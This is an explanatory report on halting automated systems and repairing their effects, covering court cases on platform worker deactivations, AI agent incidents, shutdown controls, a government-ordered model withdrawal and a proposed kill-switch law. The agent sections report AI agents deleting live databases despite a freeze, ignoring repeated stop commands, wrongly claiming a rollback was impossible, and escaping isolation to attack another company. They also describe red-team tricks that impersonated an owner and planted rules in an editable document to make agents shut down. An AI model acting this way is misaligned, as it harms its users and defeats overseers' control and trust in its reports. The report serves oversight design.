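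In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. This did not resolve Moffatt's claim, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had no reason to check it against another page.

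Moffatt's claim depended on what the chatbot had said and what Moffatt did as a result, so switching the chatbot off afterwards would have made no difference. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but more than two years later PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still presented it as the case that made the legal risk clear.

A quick correction might have helped, though. Moffatt bought the outward ticket on the day of the chat but the return ticket five days later, and the return ticket accounted for about half of the loss. If Air Canada had found the error and written to Moffatt in those five days, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying home.

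An answer that a customer hasn't yet acted on is therefore much like an in-flight action. To find these answers, the company has to keep the chat logs and search them from the first fault to the stop. It can then correct the answers that customers haven't acted on, and decide whether to honour the others or pay compensation.

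## Decisions about workers: suspending the system and repairing its decisions

When an employer turns off software that has been making decisions about its workers, those decisions stay in force. The employer therefore has more to undo than Air Canada, which could have limited the damage from its chatbot by writing to one customer before he bought his second ticket. The best-documented cases come from platforms such as Uber and Glovo, whose apps assign rides to drivers or deliveries to couriers. These companies can deactivate a worker's account, which immediately ends their income from the platform.

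### What courts and regulators found

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person must usually be able to give their view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene. Much of the litigation has therefore been about what counts as human involvement.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and Uber said that two members of its risk team made the final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that three of the decisions were fully automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. Uber had interviewed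 the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that as real human involvement. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that Uber had not shown that its team's checks were much more than symbolic.

The drivers had asked for information, so the court ordered Uber to disclose the data behind the decisions and did not restore their accounts. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). An Amsterdam court went further in April 2021 and ordered Uber to reactivate drivers' accounts within a week. But it issued that judgment by default in Uber's absence, and the company said it would contest it, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers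 fired by automated process*.

The appeal court also ruled against Ola, an Indian taxi platform that gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earning profile. The court treated calculating the fraud score as an automated decision. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to a statement by France's CNIL, *Automated decisions* (2026), software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or removed them for low ratings, with no human involved. Uber disputes this. It says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator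 fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and the regulator says the company has since stopped the practice (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

The fullest account of such a system is Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority on Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company. The authority began investigating after a courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident during a delivery. An employee disabled his account so that nobody else could use it, and the system then automatically sent a standard deactivation message.

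In 2022, Foodinho had about 36,500 active couriers, deactivated 6,369 accounts and recorded 53,861 temporary blocks. Software imposed the blocks automatically, for example when a courier held too much cash or a document had expired. Foodinho said that staff checked deactivations, but it offered no evidence that these checks affected the outcome. The search for its expert report covered only deactivations linked to an employee's email address, so it could not have found any that the software made alone.

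The authority fined Foodinho €5 million and gave it 60 days to let couriers obtain human intervention and contest automated decisions. Foodinho also had to train its staff, allow them to disregard the software's output, and regularly check that output for accuracy. The authority banned the use of couriers' biometric data but otherwise let the automated systems continue with these safeguards.

### The Platform Work Directive

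The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) makes some of these safeguards more specific. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

The directive also requires platforms to regularly evaluate the effects of the system behind the decisions, with the involvement of workers' representatives. Platforms that find a high risk of discrimination must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or stopping its use.

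Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, put the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to court, but that is slow. Until a country acts, its workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and have to rely on the GDPR.

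That protection may also become narrower. PPC Land reports that the Commission has proposed rewriting the GDPR's rule so that a company could sometimes let software decide alone even if a person could have made the decision.

### What remains after the model is off

Switching off a model can leave its earlier decisions in effect, as Foodinho's procedure shows. When the company began to deactivate an account, it suspended the courier and sent a termination letter if the courier did not reply within six days. If Foodinho had found a fault on the second day and only turned off the fraud detection, the courier would have remained locked out and could still have lost the account four days later.

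Scores can affect workers for even longer. Foodinho calculated an "excellence score" from each courier's last 28 days of work, based on deliveries, missed shifts, customer ratings and hours worked at the busiest times. Couriers with higher scores could book shifts first. If a wrongful block makes a courier miss a shift and the software records a no-show, the courier may get worse shifts after returning. The 28 days don't have to be consecutive, so the no-show probably wouldn't expire during the block.

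In November 2023, a court in Palermo found three of the four measures discriminatory. It ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination and adopt a plan to remove its effects, a broader task than correcting the formula.

A company may not know which scores it still holds. Foodinho's system gave every Italian courier a fixed rating of 4.5, left over from a version of the app that the company had stopped using in 2021. Foodinho learned of the rating during the authority's inspection.

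### Repairing a faulty identity check

Foodinho also had a faulty check that required couriers to confirm their identity with a selfie. Bugs sometimes closed the app partway through, and the system recorded this as a failed check. Because this could wrongly block couriers, Foodinho suspended the check in July 2022. It brought the check back for 3% of active couriers in February 2023 and extended it in stages to about a third by mid-March while looking for errors.

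The return to service was technically careful, but the authority later found that Foodinho had no valid legal basis for processing the couriers' biometric data. The approval should therefore also have included a legal check.

Suppose a similar platform releases a faulty update and discovers the problem ten days later. By then, 600 couriers have a false or doubtful failure on record.

| Group | Couriers | If the platform only turns the check off | Repair |
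|---|---|---|---|
| Account terminated | 60 | They stay locked out | Restore access, review, correct the record, pay |
| Account locked, six-day reply period running | 290 | They stay locked out and may lose their accounts | Cancel the deadline, restore access, review, pay |
| Locked out earlier, now back at work | 50 | They keep the failure on record and lose the pay | Correct the record, pay |
| Failed once, never locked out | 200 | The failure still counts in their fraud score | Correct the record |

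The platform should first freeze adverse decisions. The software could still flag accounts, but it could not lock one, lower a score or send a termination letter. This control works best in the system that manages accounts, because it then covers every model that can affect them. Shifts and payments should continue as normal.

The next step is to restore access for the 350 couriers who can't work. If each normally earns €60 a day, together they lose €21,000 for every further day they are locked out. Some may have been letting other people use their accounts. If 5% were, the reasoning used for the sepsis alerts implies that keeping an account locked for another day is worthwhile only if an impostor would do more than 0.95 × €60 / 0.05 = €1,140 of harm that day.

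That seems unlikely for food deliveries but plausible for a taxi service, where a passenger would be alone with an unidentified driver. In the taxi case, staff could make a five-minute video call to each driver before restoring access. Ten people could complete 350 calls in about three hours.

Before engineers repair the app, the platform should save the faulty version, its settings, the logs and the messages it sent. These records can contradict what a company believes about its own system. Foodinho said it did not deactivate couriers in Italy for giving up too many orders, but its records showed that staff used this as a reason. Preserving evidence doesn't justify keeping every selfie, since error logs and results will usually be enough. The Italian authority ordered Foodinho to delete its biometric data within 30 days.

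To find everyone affected, the platform should search for all couriers who faced the check after the update. If it counts only complaints, it will miss couriers who gave up without complaining. A search like the one in Foodinho's expert report would miss every automatic lockout.

A person then has to decide each case again, without treating the faulty result as evidence. That person needs the authority to overrule the software and should hear from the courier. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 350 cases would take ten people just under nine hours. The platform can restore access before the reviews, so couriers don't lose more pay while they wait.

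Finally, the platform should compensate the couriers it wrongly locked out. If the 350 lost five days on average and the 50 already back at work lost two, the total comes to €111,000, minus the share of any couriers the review finds broke the rules. Missed bonuses would increase the total. The platform should estimate lost earnings from its own records, because a courier locked out of the app may be unable to see them.

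### Who may call for a stop

Managers usually have the authority to stop the system, but they mostly see totals, and a sudden rise in lockouts can look like successful fraud detection. A courier whose genuine selfie has just been rejected knows that the check is wrong in at least one case, but can't stop the system.

A sensible arrangement would let a worker pause the decision against them, unless there is a serious safety risk, but not the whole system. Matching complaints could trigger a wider pause. For example, five reports of the same error in a day might freeze all lockouts until a manager has investigated.

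Unions and other representatives can spot patterns that individual workers can't. They should be able to request a freeze and get a written answer the same day, and any refusal should go to someone outside the fraud team. Workers also need to know that they can object. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which almost 40% of people were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them. Every lockout message should therefore explain how to use that right.

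Regulators can ban a practice, as the Italian authority did with facial recognition, but they usually act far too late to stop a fault in progress. The French regulator received the drivers' complaint about Uber in 2020, and the fine came six years later. Court cases are slow too. The foundation WIE International is suing Uber over software that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Such claims may win compensation or change future practice, but companies still need an internal way to halt decisions within hours.

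### Fraud, safety and gaming

Employers have good reasons to object to an automatic pause. Some workers cheat, and a dishonest driver could contest every lockout to keep working a few more days. A dangerous driver who stays on the road during a review could injure someone. Fraud controls can also protect workers. Foodinho said its identity checks were meant to combat *caporalato*, the illegal exploitation of workers by middlemen.

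Uber also argued that explaining its fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. The Amsterdam appeal court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all information about the automated decisions. A platform can tell a driver which trips looked suspicious, and why, without publishing its thresholds.

Most of these concerns call for a narrow restriction while a person reviews the case. Foodinho's software already took a courier's cash into account when it assigned orders, yet a courier who held too much cash could have their whole account blocked. Stopping only cash orders would have limited the risk and let the courier keep working.

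| Concern | What to restrict during the review | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A courier holds too much cash | Cash orders | Orders paid by card |
| A driver seems to take detours to raise fares | Payment for the disputed distance | Rides at a fixed price |
| A driver fails an identity check | New rides until staff confirm who is driving | Access to earnings, records and support |
| A passenger reports an assault | All rides | Access to earnings, records and a rapid review |
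| Customers give low ratings | Nothing | All work |

Fixed deadlines would reduce gaming. The platform could review safety cases within hours and most others within two days. A second objection based on the same evidence would not extend the pause. If the platform suspends someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong, it should pay them for the time they lost.

The directive probably requires a person to impose even these narrow restrictions, so the platform needs staff on duty whenever people are working. The staffing cost may be modest. Foodinho made 53,861 blocks in 2022, or about 148 a day. At five minutes each, these would take around 12 hours of staff time a day, for a workforce of more than 36,000. Five minutes is enough to check an expired document, but fraud cases would need longer.

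### When the fault affects hiring

The directive covers only platform work, but the same repair is needed when software screens job applicants. Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications for ten jobs, and a fault makes the software misread employment dates and reject 300 people. If those applicants were as good as the rest, about three of the ten jobs should have gone to them.

Turning the software off doesn't reopen applications it has already rejected. The employer should hold any unsent rejections, delay further offers and have a person read the 300 applications, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. It should honour the offers it has already made. It also needs to remove the faulty scores from its database, because recruiters may search it when the next job opens.

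If all ten jobs have gone, the employer can offer interviews for similar vacancies to the applicants who should have reached that stage. Compensation is harder to calculate than for the couriers, because nobody can tell which three of the 300 would have got jobs. On average, each lost a 1% chance of being hired.

Colorado's SB 26-189 introduces a right to human review in January 2027. A review helps a rejected applicant much less once somebody else has been given the job. An employer that screens applicants with software could therefore keep some vacancies open until it has dealt with any requests for review.

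## AI agents that act in other systems: why stopping the program is not enough

An AI agent sends commands to email accounts, databases, banks and other systems, many of which belong to other organisations. Its effects therefore spread more widely than those of faulty hiring software, whose rejections an employer can find in its own database after turning the software off. Stopping the agent's program prevents it from sending new commands but does not cancel or reverse those it has already sent.

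### Two agents that kept going

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. His project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

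The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands, and the deletion finished before anyone could interrupt it, so Lemkin could only try to recover the data. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduced. An agent's description of the damage is only model output, so staff should check the system itself before they give up on a recovery. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, and it began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

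In the second case, the user saw the damage happening. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to replace its record of the conversation with a shorter version, and her instruction was lost. Yue explained this in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

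At 6:00 in the evening, a Meta AI director asked from her phone what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept sending commands to delete old mail. It stopped only after she ran to the computer it was running on and ended every process there, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

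PC Gamer quoted a reply to Yue's post which said that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, though she would have had to send it several times if other tasks were waiting. Her screenshots show only longer messages. If the reply is right, the control depended on a frightened user knowing the exact wording, whereas an emergency stop on a machine needs only a push. Yue could probably also have withdrawn the agent's access to her email account from her phone. The evidence is mainly her own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the episode wasn't real.

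### Six places to halt an agent

The model that requests an agent's actions and the program that carries them out usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such a system. In the table, the provider is the firm that supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own work.

| Place | What stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
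|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions it has already issued | Provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Use of that connection | The program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program | A copy that starts elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | Answers to the program's requests | The program and the commands it has sent | Provider |
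| The processors | Access to computing power | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Everything on that equipment | Effects in other systems | Utility or data centre |

The deployer can normally use only the second and third, so its plan should rest mainly on those. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that staff need to work out what happened. None of the six undoes a payment, a sent message or a changed record. Perez calls these completed effects the "blind spot" of stopping.

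Operators can also intervene by cutting off communication between agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages by improvising a message board in a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. They also got out onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closing their message channel would have disrupted their coordination, though each agent could still have acted alone.

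Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Until then, only OpenAI could halt the agents, and it did not know they were responsible. A deployer could be in OpenAI's position if its agent damages a supplier's system, so the supplier needs a quick way to find out whose agent it is and whom to call.

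### A practical order

Perez's list is not a shutdown sequence, and he finds no law that prescribes one. The following order makes sense for most business agents.

1. **Block new actions.** If all the agent's commands pass through one checkpoint, staff can set it to refuse everything. This is fast, and easy to reverse if the alarm was false.
2. **Revoke credentials.** These are the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to other systems. Revoking them closes any route that bypasses the checkpoint.
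3. **Cancel queued work.** Staff look for scheduled tasks, unsent messages and pending payments, and begin with whatever is due first.
4. **Halt the program.** This includes any copies or helper agents, and any software that would restart them automatically.
5. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the records, settings and stored memory before anyone repairs or restarts the agent.
6. **Check outside effects.** Staff compare the agent's records with those of the bank, the email service and every other system it could reach.

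Stopping the program comes fourth because the program can do little harm once it has lost its access, whereas a queued payment may go out at any moment. If an agent is deleting files on the computer it runs on, however, stopping the program comes first. If several people are available, one can cancel payments while another stops the program.

Revoking an agent's digital key may not stop the agent immediately, because some services check only that the key is genuine and has not expired. An agent that makes 80 payments an hour could make up to 80 more with a revoked key that lasts another hour, but only six or seven with one that lasts five minutes. The agent also needs its own account, because revoking its access to one it shares with the finance team would lock out the people who have to cancel the payments.

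Helper agents complicate this further because they may have their own credentials. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes limiting each agent to permissions that everyone above it in the chain of delegation also holds. Removing a permission at the top would then remove it from every agent below. Tallam has tested the software that makes these decisions, but not a complete system with a live agent.

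### Pending and completed payments

Suppose a company's agent pays 80 supplier invoices an hour, averaging €2,000 each. At 13:00, an update disables the check on changes to suppliers' bank details, and forged invoices begin to get through. Staff order a stop at 14:00, after the agent has issued 80 more payments.

| Where the payment is | Number | Value | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's payment software, waiting for the next batch | 12 | €24,000 | Cancel it themselves |
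| At the bank, due to leave that evening | 28 | €56,000 | Cancel it with the bank before the cut-off |
| Sent, but the bank has not confirmed it | 5 | €10,000 | Ask the bank what happened |
| Completed | 35 | €70,000 | Check it and try to recover the money if it was fraudulent |

The bank replies that the five unconfirmed payments went through, so 40 payments are complete and staff have cancelled the other 40. If one in five was fraudulent, the cancellations saved €16,000, and another €16,000 has gone to criminals. If staff had only stopped the agent's program, the payment software and the bank would have sent all 80, and the loss would have been €32,000.

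If staff assume that the five unconfirmed payments failed and send them again, the company pays €10,000 twice. A unique reference on each payment reduces this risk, because a bank that checks references can reject the repeat.

Cancelling payments also creates work. Of the 40 cancelled payments, 32 were genuine, and those suppliers still expect their money. Somebody has to check the invoices and pay the genuine ones another way, so the list of cancellations should go straight to the people who provide the fallback.

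The company might not need to block every payment. Tallam's design has six responses between allowing an action and refusing it: pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the command, hold it until some condition is met, or roll it back afterwards. Payments to suppliers with unchanged bank details could continue, while those to new accounts waited until someone had phoned the supplier. Staff need to know what the fault is before they can block payments selectively, so a complete block is safer while they are still looking for it.

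### Compensating actions and their limits

The eight fraudulent payments that went through need a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. The company can ask its bank to request the money back. Each original payment stays on record, and any money returned appears as a second transaction.

Compensating for an agent's action often depends on someone else. An honest supplier will usually return an overpayment, but a fraudster will probably have moved the money. Some effects can't be fully undone. A second email can correct the first, but it can't make the recipient forget confidential information. Restoring a deleted record doesn't reverse the decisions people made while it was missing.

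The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, described a small example of this problem in August 2026. An AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal (ASD, 2026). Gym staff might be able to put the customer back on the list, but that would be little use once the class had taken place.

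The repair can also do damage. If the invoice agent's log is wrong, a program that reverses every payment in it may take money back from genuine suppliers. People should work from the bank's records and leave the faulty agent out of the repair. They also need to reverse related actions together. If the agent saved a fraudster's bank details before paying the invoice, and people recovered the money but left those details in place, the next payment would go to the same account.

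Where possible, it is better to delay when an action becomes final. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took one command and nine seconds, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on the cloud company Railway's blog, reproduces the command, which was a request for Railway to delete a storage volume.

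Railway later recovered the data. Its website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the interface that programs use deleted them immediately. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay protects customers even if nobody stops the agent in time, but it suits deletions much better than payments or messages, which often need to arrive promptly.

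### Checking who ordered the stop

Attackers can also use a stop command against an agent. The earlier example of an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents that people could message on the chat platform Discord. The stranger was a researcher using the display name of the agent's owner, Chris.

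The trick failed at first because Discord gives each account a fixed ID, and the agent detected that the ID still belonged to the same stranger. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation. There the agent accepted the display name as proof of ownership and obeyed the researcher.

The deleted files held the agent's memory and settings, which is another reason to keep logs where the agent can't change them. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed ID in the agent's standing instructions, though this works only on platforms that have such IDs. Perez goes further and proposes that separate software verify who sent the command and whether that person is allowed to order that particular stop. Neither the stop nor the check on who ordered it should ever depend on the agent's cooperation.

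Commands from other agents need the same check. In another test, an outsider persuaded an agent to adopt rules in an online document that the outsider could edit. The outsider then added a "Security Test Day" on which the agent was to make other agents shut down, and the agent tried. If the other agents had obeyed, the outsider could have halted the whole group without contacting each one.

Authentication can delay an urgent stop. Somebody who has just watched an agent delete 100 emails should not have to find a forgotten password before stopping it. The answer is probably to let any logged-in employee pause the agent, but require stronger authentication for deletion, changes of ownership and restarts. A false alarm that pauses the invoice agent for 15 minutes delays about 20 payments, while deleting its files or giving a stranger control of it is much worse. Recording who ordered each pause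 would help the company deal with anyone who repeatedly used pauses to disrupt the work.

For physical equipment that an AI agent operates, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. He imagines a child alone in a kitchen while an agent lets a connected oven overheat. The child has no account and does not understand the system. Someone might use the control as a prank, but that risk is easier to accept than the risk of a fire.

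### Guidance from the UK and Singapore

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed-off environment). Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

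The NCSC also wants organisations to monitor agents and be able to trace each action to a particular system or user. They should keep an emergency shutdown that lets them quickly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. This is sensible advice, but the phrase could mislead, because stopping the invoice agent would have left 28 payments waiting at the bank.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, earlier NCSC guidance said an organisation should decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The New Business text adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene. It also recommends temporary credentials, which would shorten the delay after a revocation.

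An international meeting of researchers, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026 led to more detailed guidance. Under the guidance's principle of interruptibility, people must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent can't tamper with. Developers should build these controls outside the model's reasoning, with steps that range from slowing the agent down to shutting it down completely. Deployers should decide how serious a problem must be to trigger each step.

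The guidance also makes whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects. That may be the deployer, the cloud company or both. Reversing the effects is the hardest part to put into practice. A cloud company can restore a database that it hosts, as Railway did, but it can't take money out of a fraudster's bank account. The duty is realistic only if the deployer has made arrangements with its bank and the other organisations whose systems the agent uses.

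### Are excessive permissions the real fault?

Many of these incidents seem to be failures to limit what an agent could do, more than failures to stop it. The founder of PocketOS, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent had been working in a test environment, but a credential with broad permissions also let it reach the live one. Railway's interface then deleted the database volume, which also held the backups, without asking for confirmation.

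On this view, a better stop control would hardly have mattered, because nobody can notice a fault, decide what to do and act within nine seconds. Replit's main fix was also to limit access. Even Yue's agent only needed to read her email while it was making suggestions, so it didn't need permission to delete until she had approved the list.

The criticism is largely right about sudden, destructive actions. But an agent's job often requires the action that can go wrong. The invoice agent can't pay genuine suppliers without permission to make payments. Limits on access also don't halt a system that is already running, as Perez points out about the standard security advice on excessive permissions.

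Tallam adds that permitted actions can be harmful in combination. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and to send email outside the company, but it should not include the file's contents in such an email. A control that judges each request separately will miss this. Tallam's design tracks what the agent has already done and can block the email, but someone has to anticipate the dangerous combination.

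Limits can also be too loose to contain a fault that lasts for hours. Suppose the company caps each invoice payment at €2,000 and every payment is for that amount. With the same fault, the agent would still send criminals €32,000 in an hour, or €256,000 over an eight-hour day, without exceeding the cap. A daily limit would help, but it would have to allow for the €1.28 million of invoices in a normal day. In this case the company needs someone to notice the fraud and stop the payments, whereas PocketOS needed a credential that could not reach its live database.

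## When the provider or a government withdraws the model

Most companies that use AI agents buy the underlying model from another firm. That provider can withdraw the model, and a government can order it to. The deployer then loses the model, possibly without being told why, and has to keep its work going until the model returns. This happened in June 2026 to customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

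### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards.

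Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models stayed up past that deadline. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Even a business that heard of the order immediately had less than five hours to prepare.

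The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A provider can limit a stop to certain users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. Better nationality checks might not have kept the models online, though. When Anthropic's chief executive told the commerce secretary that the order meant taking the models offline, the secretary replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

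Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The directive remains unpublished, so it is hard to judge how strong the government's case was.

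There is little evidence of how much businesses lost from the withdrawal. Alistair Carns, a British MP, wrote that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it (CXM, 2026), but he gave no figures. The losses may have been small, because Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations would have moved essential work to it, and older models such as Opus 4.8 kept running. Losing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would probably do far more damage.

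Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible, so customers of those services may have waited longer.

### Planning for the loss of a model

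A deployer first needs an inventory of the work that depends on each model. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a research firm's commentary on the withdrawal, recommends listing every workflow that names a single model in its code. The inventory should also cover software from other suppliers, which may use the same model without the deployer knowing. For an insurer, part of it might look like this:

| Work | If the model disappears | Planned response |
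|---|---|---|
| Drafting marketing emails | Emails go out late | Wait |
| Answering questions about policies | Customers wait longer | Switch to an older model that the insurer has already tested |
| Picking out urgent claims | Someone who has lost their home may wait days for money | Staff sort the claims until a tested substitute is ready |

An older model from the same provider is often the easiest substitute, and it would have worked in June. It would fail if an order or outage covered the whole provider. Forrester suggests considering providers in other regions and models that a company runs on its own computers. A model the company runs itself is the hardest for an outsider to withdraw, but the company has to maintain and secure it.

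The deployer should have enough staff ready to do the most serious tasks by hand, as the chatbot closures showed. It also has to decide what its own software does when the model stops responding. If a provider cuts off the refund agent's model, the program that carries out refunds still has its passwords and may keep retrying or leave a case half finished. The program should stop taking new work and pass open cases to staff.

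A contract can require the provider to alert a named contact as soon as it receives a government order to withdraw a model, unless the law forbids this, and to give longer notice before retiring a model for commercial reasons. It can't guarantee 30 days' notice of a government order that takes effect immediately. The contract should also settle refunds, access to stored records, and how the provider will describe any changes when the model returns.

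### Why an untested substitute is a new risk

Software can redirect requests to another model within seconds, but this is dangerous unless the deployer has tested the second model on the same work.

Suppose the insurer gets 2,000 claims a day, of which 100 are urgent. Its usual model misses 1% of the urgent claims, or one a day. An untested substitute misses 5%, or five a day. Over 19 days, the substitute would miss 95 urgent claims, compared with 19 for the usual model. The insurer might not notice, because the substitute would process the same number of claims and write equally fluent summaries.

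A quick trial of the substitute on the day of the withdrawal would give the insurer little protection. A model that misses 5% of urgent claims has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of catching all 20 in a trial. In a trial of 300, it would miss about 15 and the usual model about three, a difference the insurer is much more likely to notice. But somebody has to establish the right answer for all 300 claims, so the insurer should run this larger trial before it needs the substitute.

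Instructions written for one model may also work badly with another, as Knight Capital's old code did with its new orders. In regulated work, the insurer may have to show that it tested the system it used, and its approvals and privacy agreements may cover only the original model. Sending injured customers' medical details to a new provider could break the law even if the new model sorts claims correctly.

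For work like this, the insurer should turn off automatic switching between models unless the substitute has passed the same tests and legal checks as the original. Until then, the substitute could suggest an order for the claims while a person reads each one.

### Proposed shutdown laws in the United States

The government used an export control against Fable because the US has no law specifically about stopping AI systems. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would create one. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

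Lieu's draft of 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require these companies to be able to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour its developer or operator did not intend. The company would carry out the order itself. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating records, notify users where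 practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which government inspectors would then check.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

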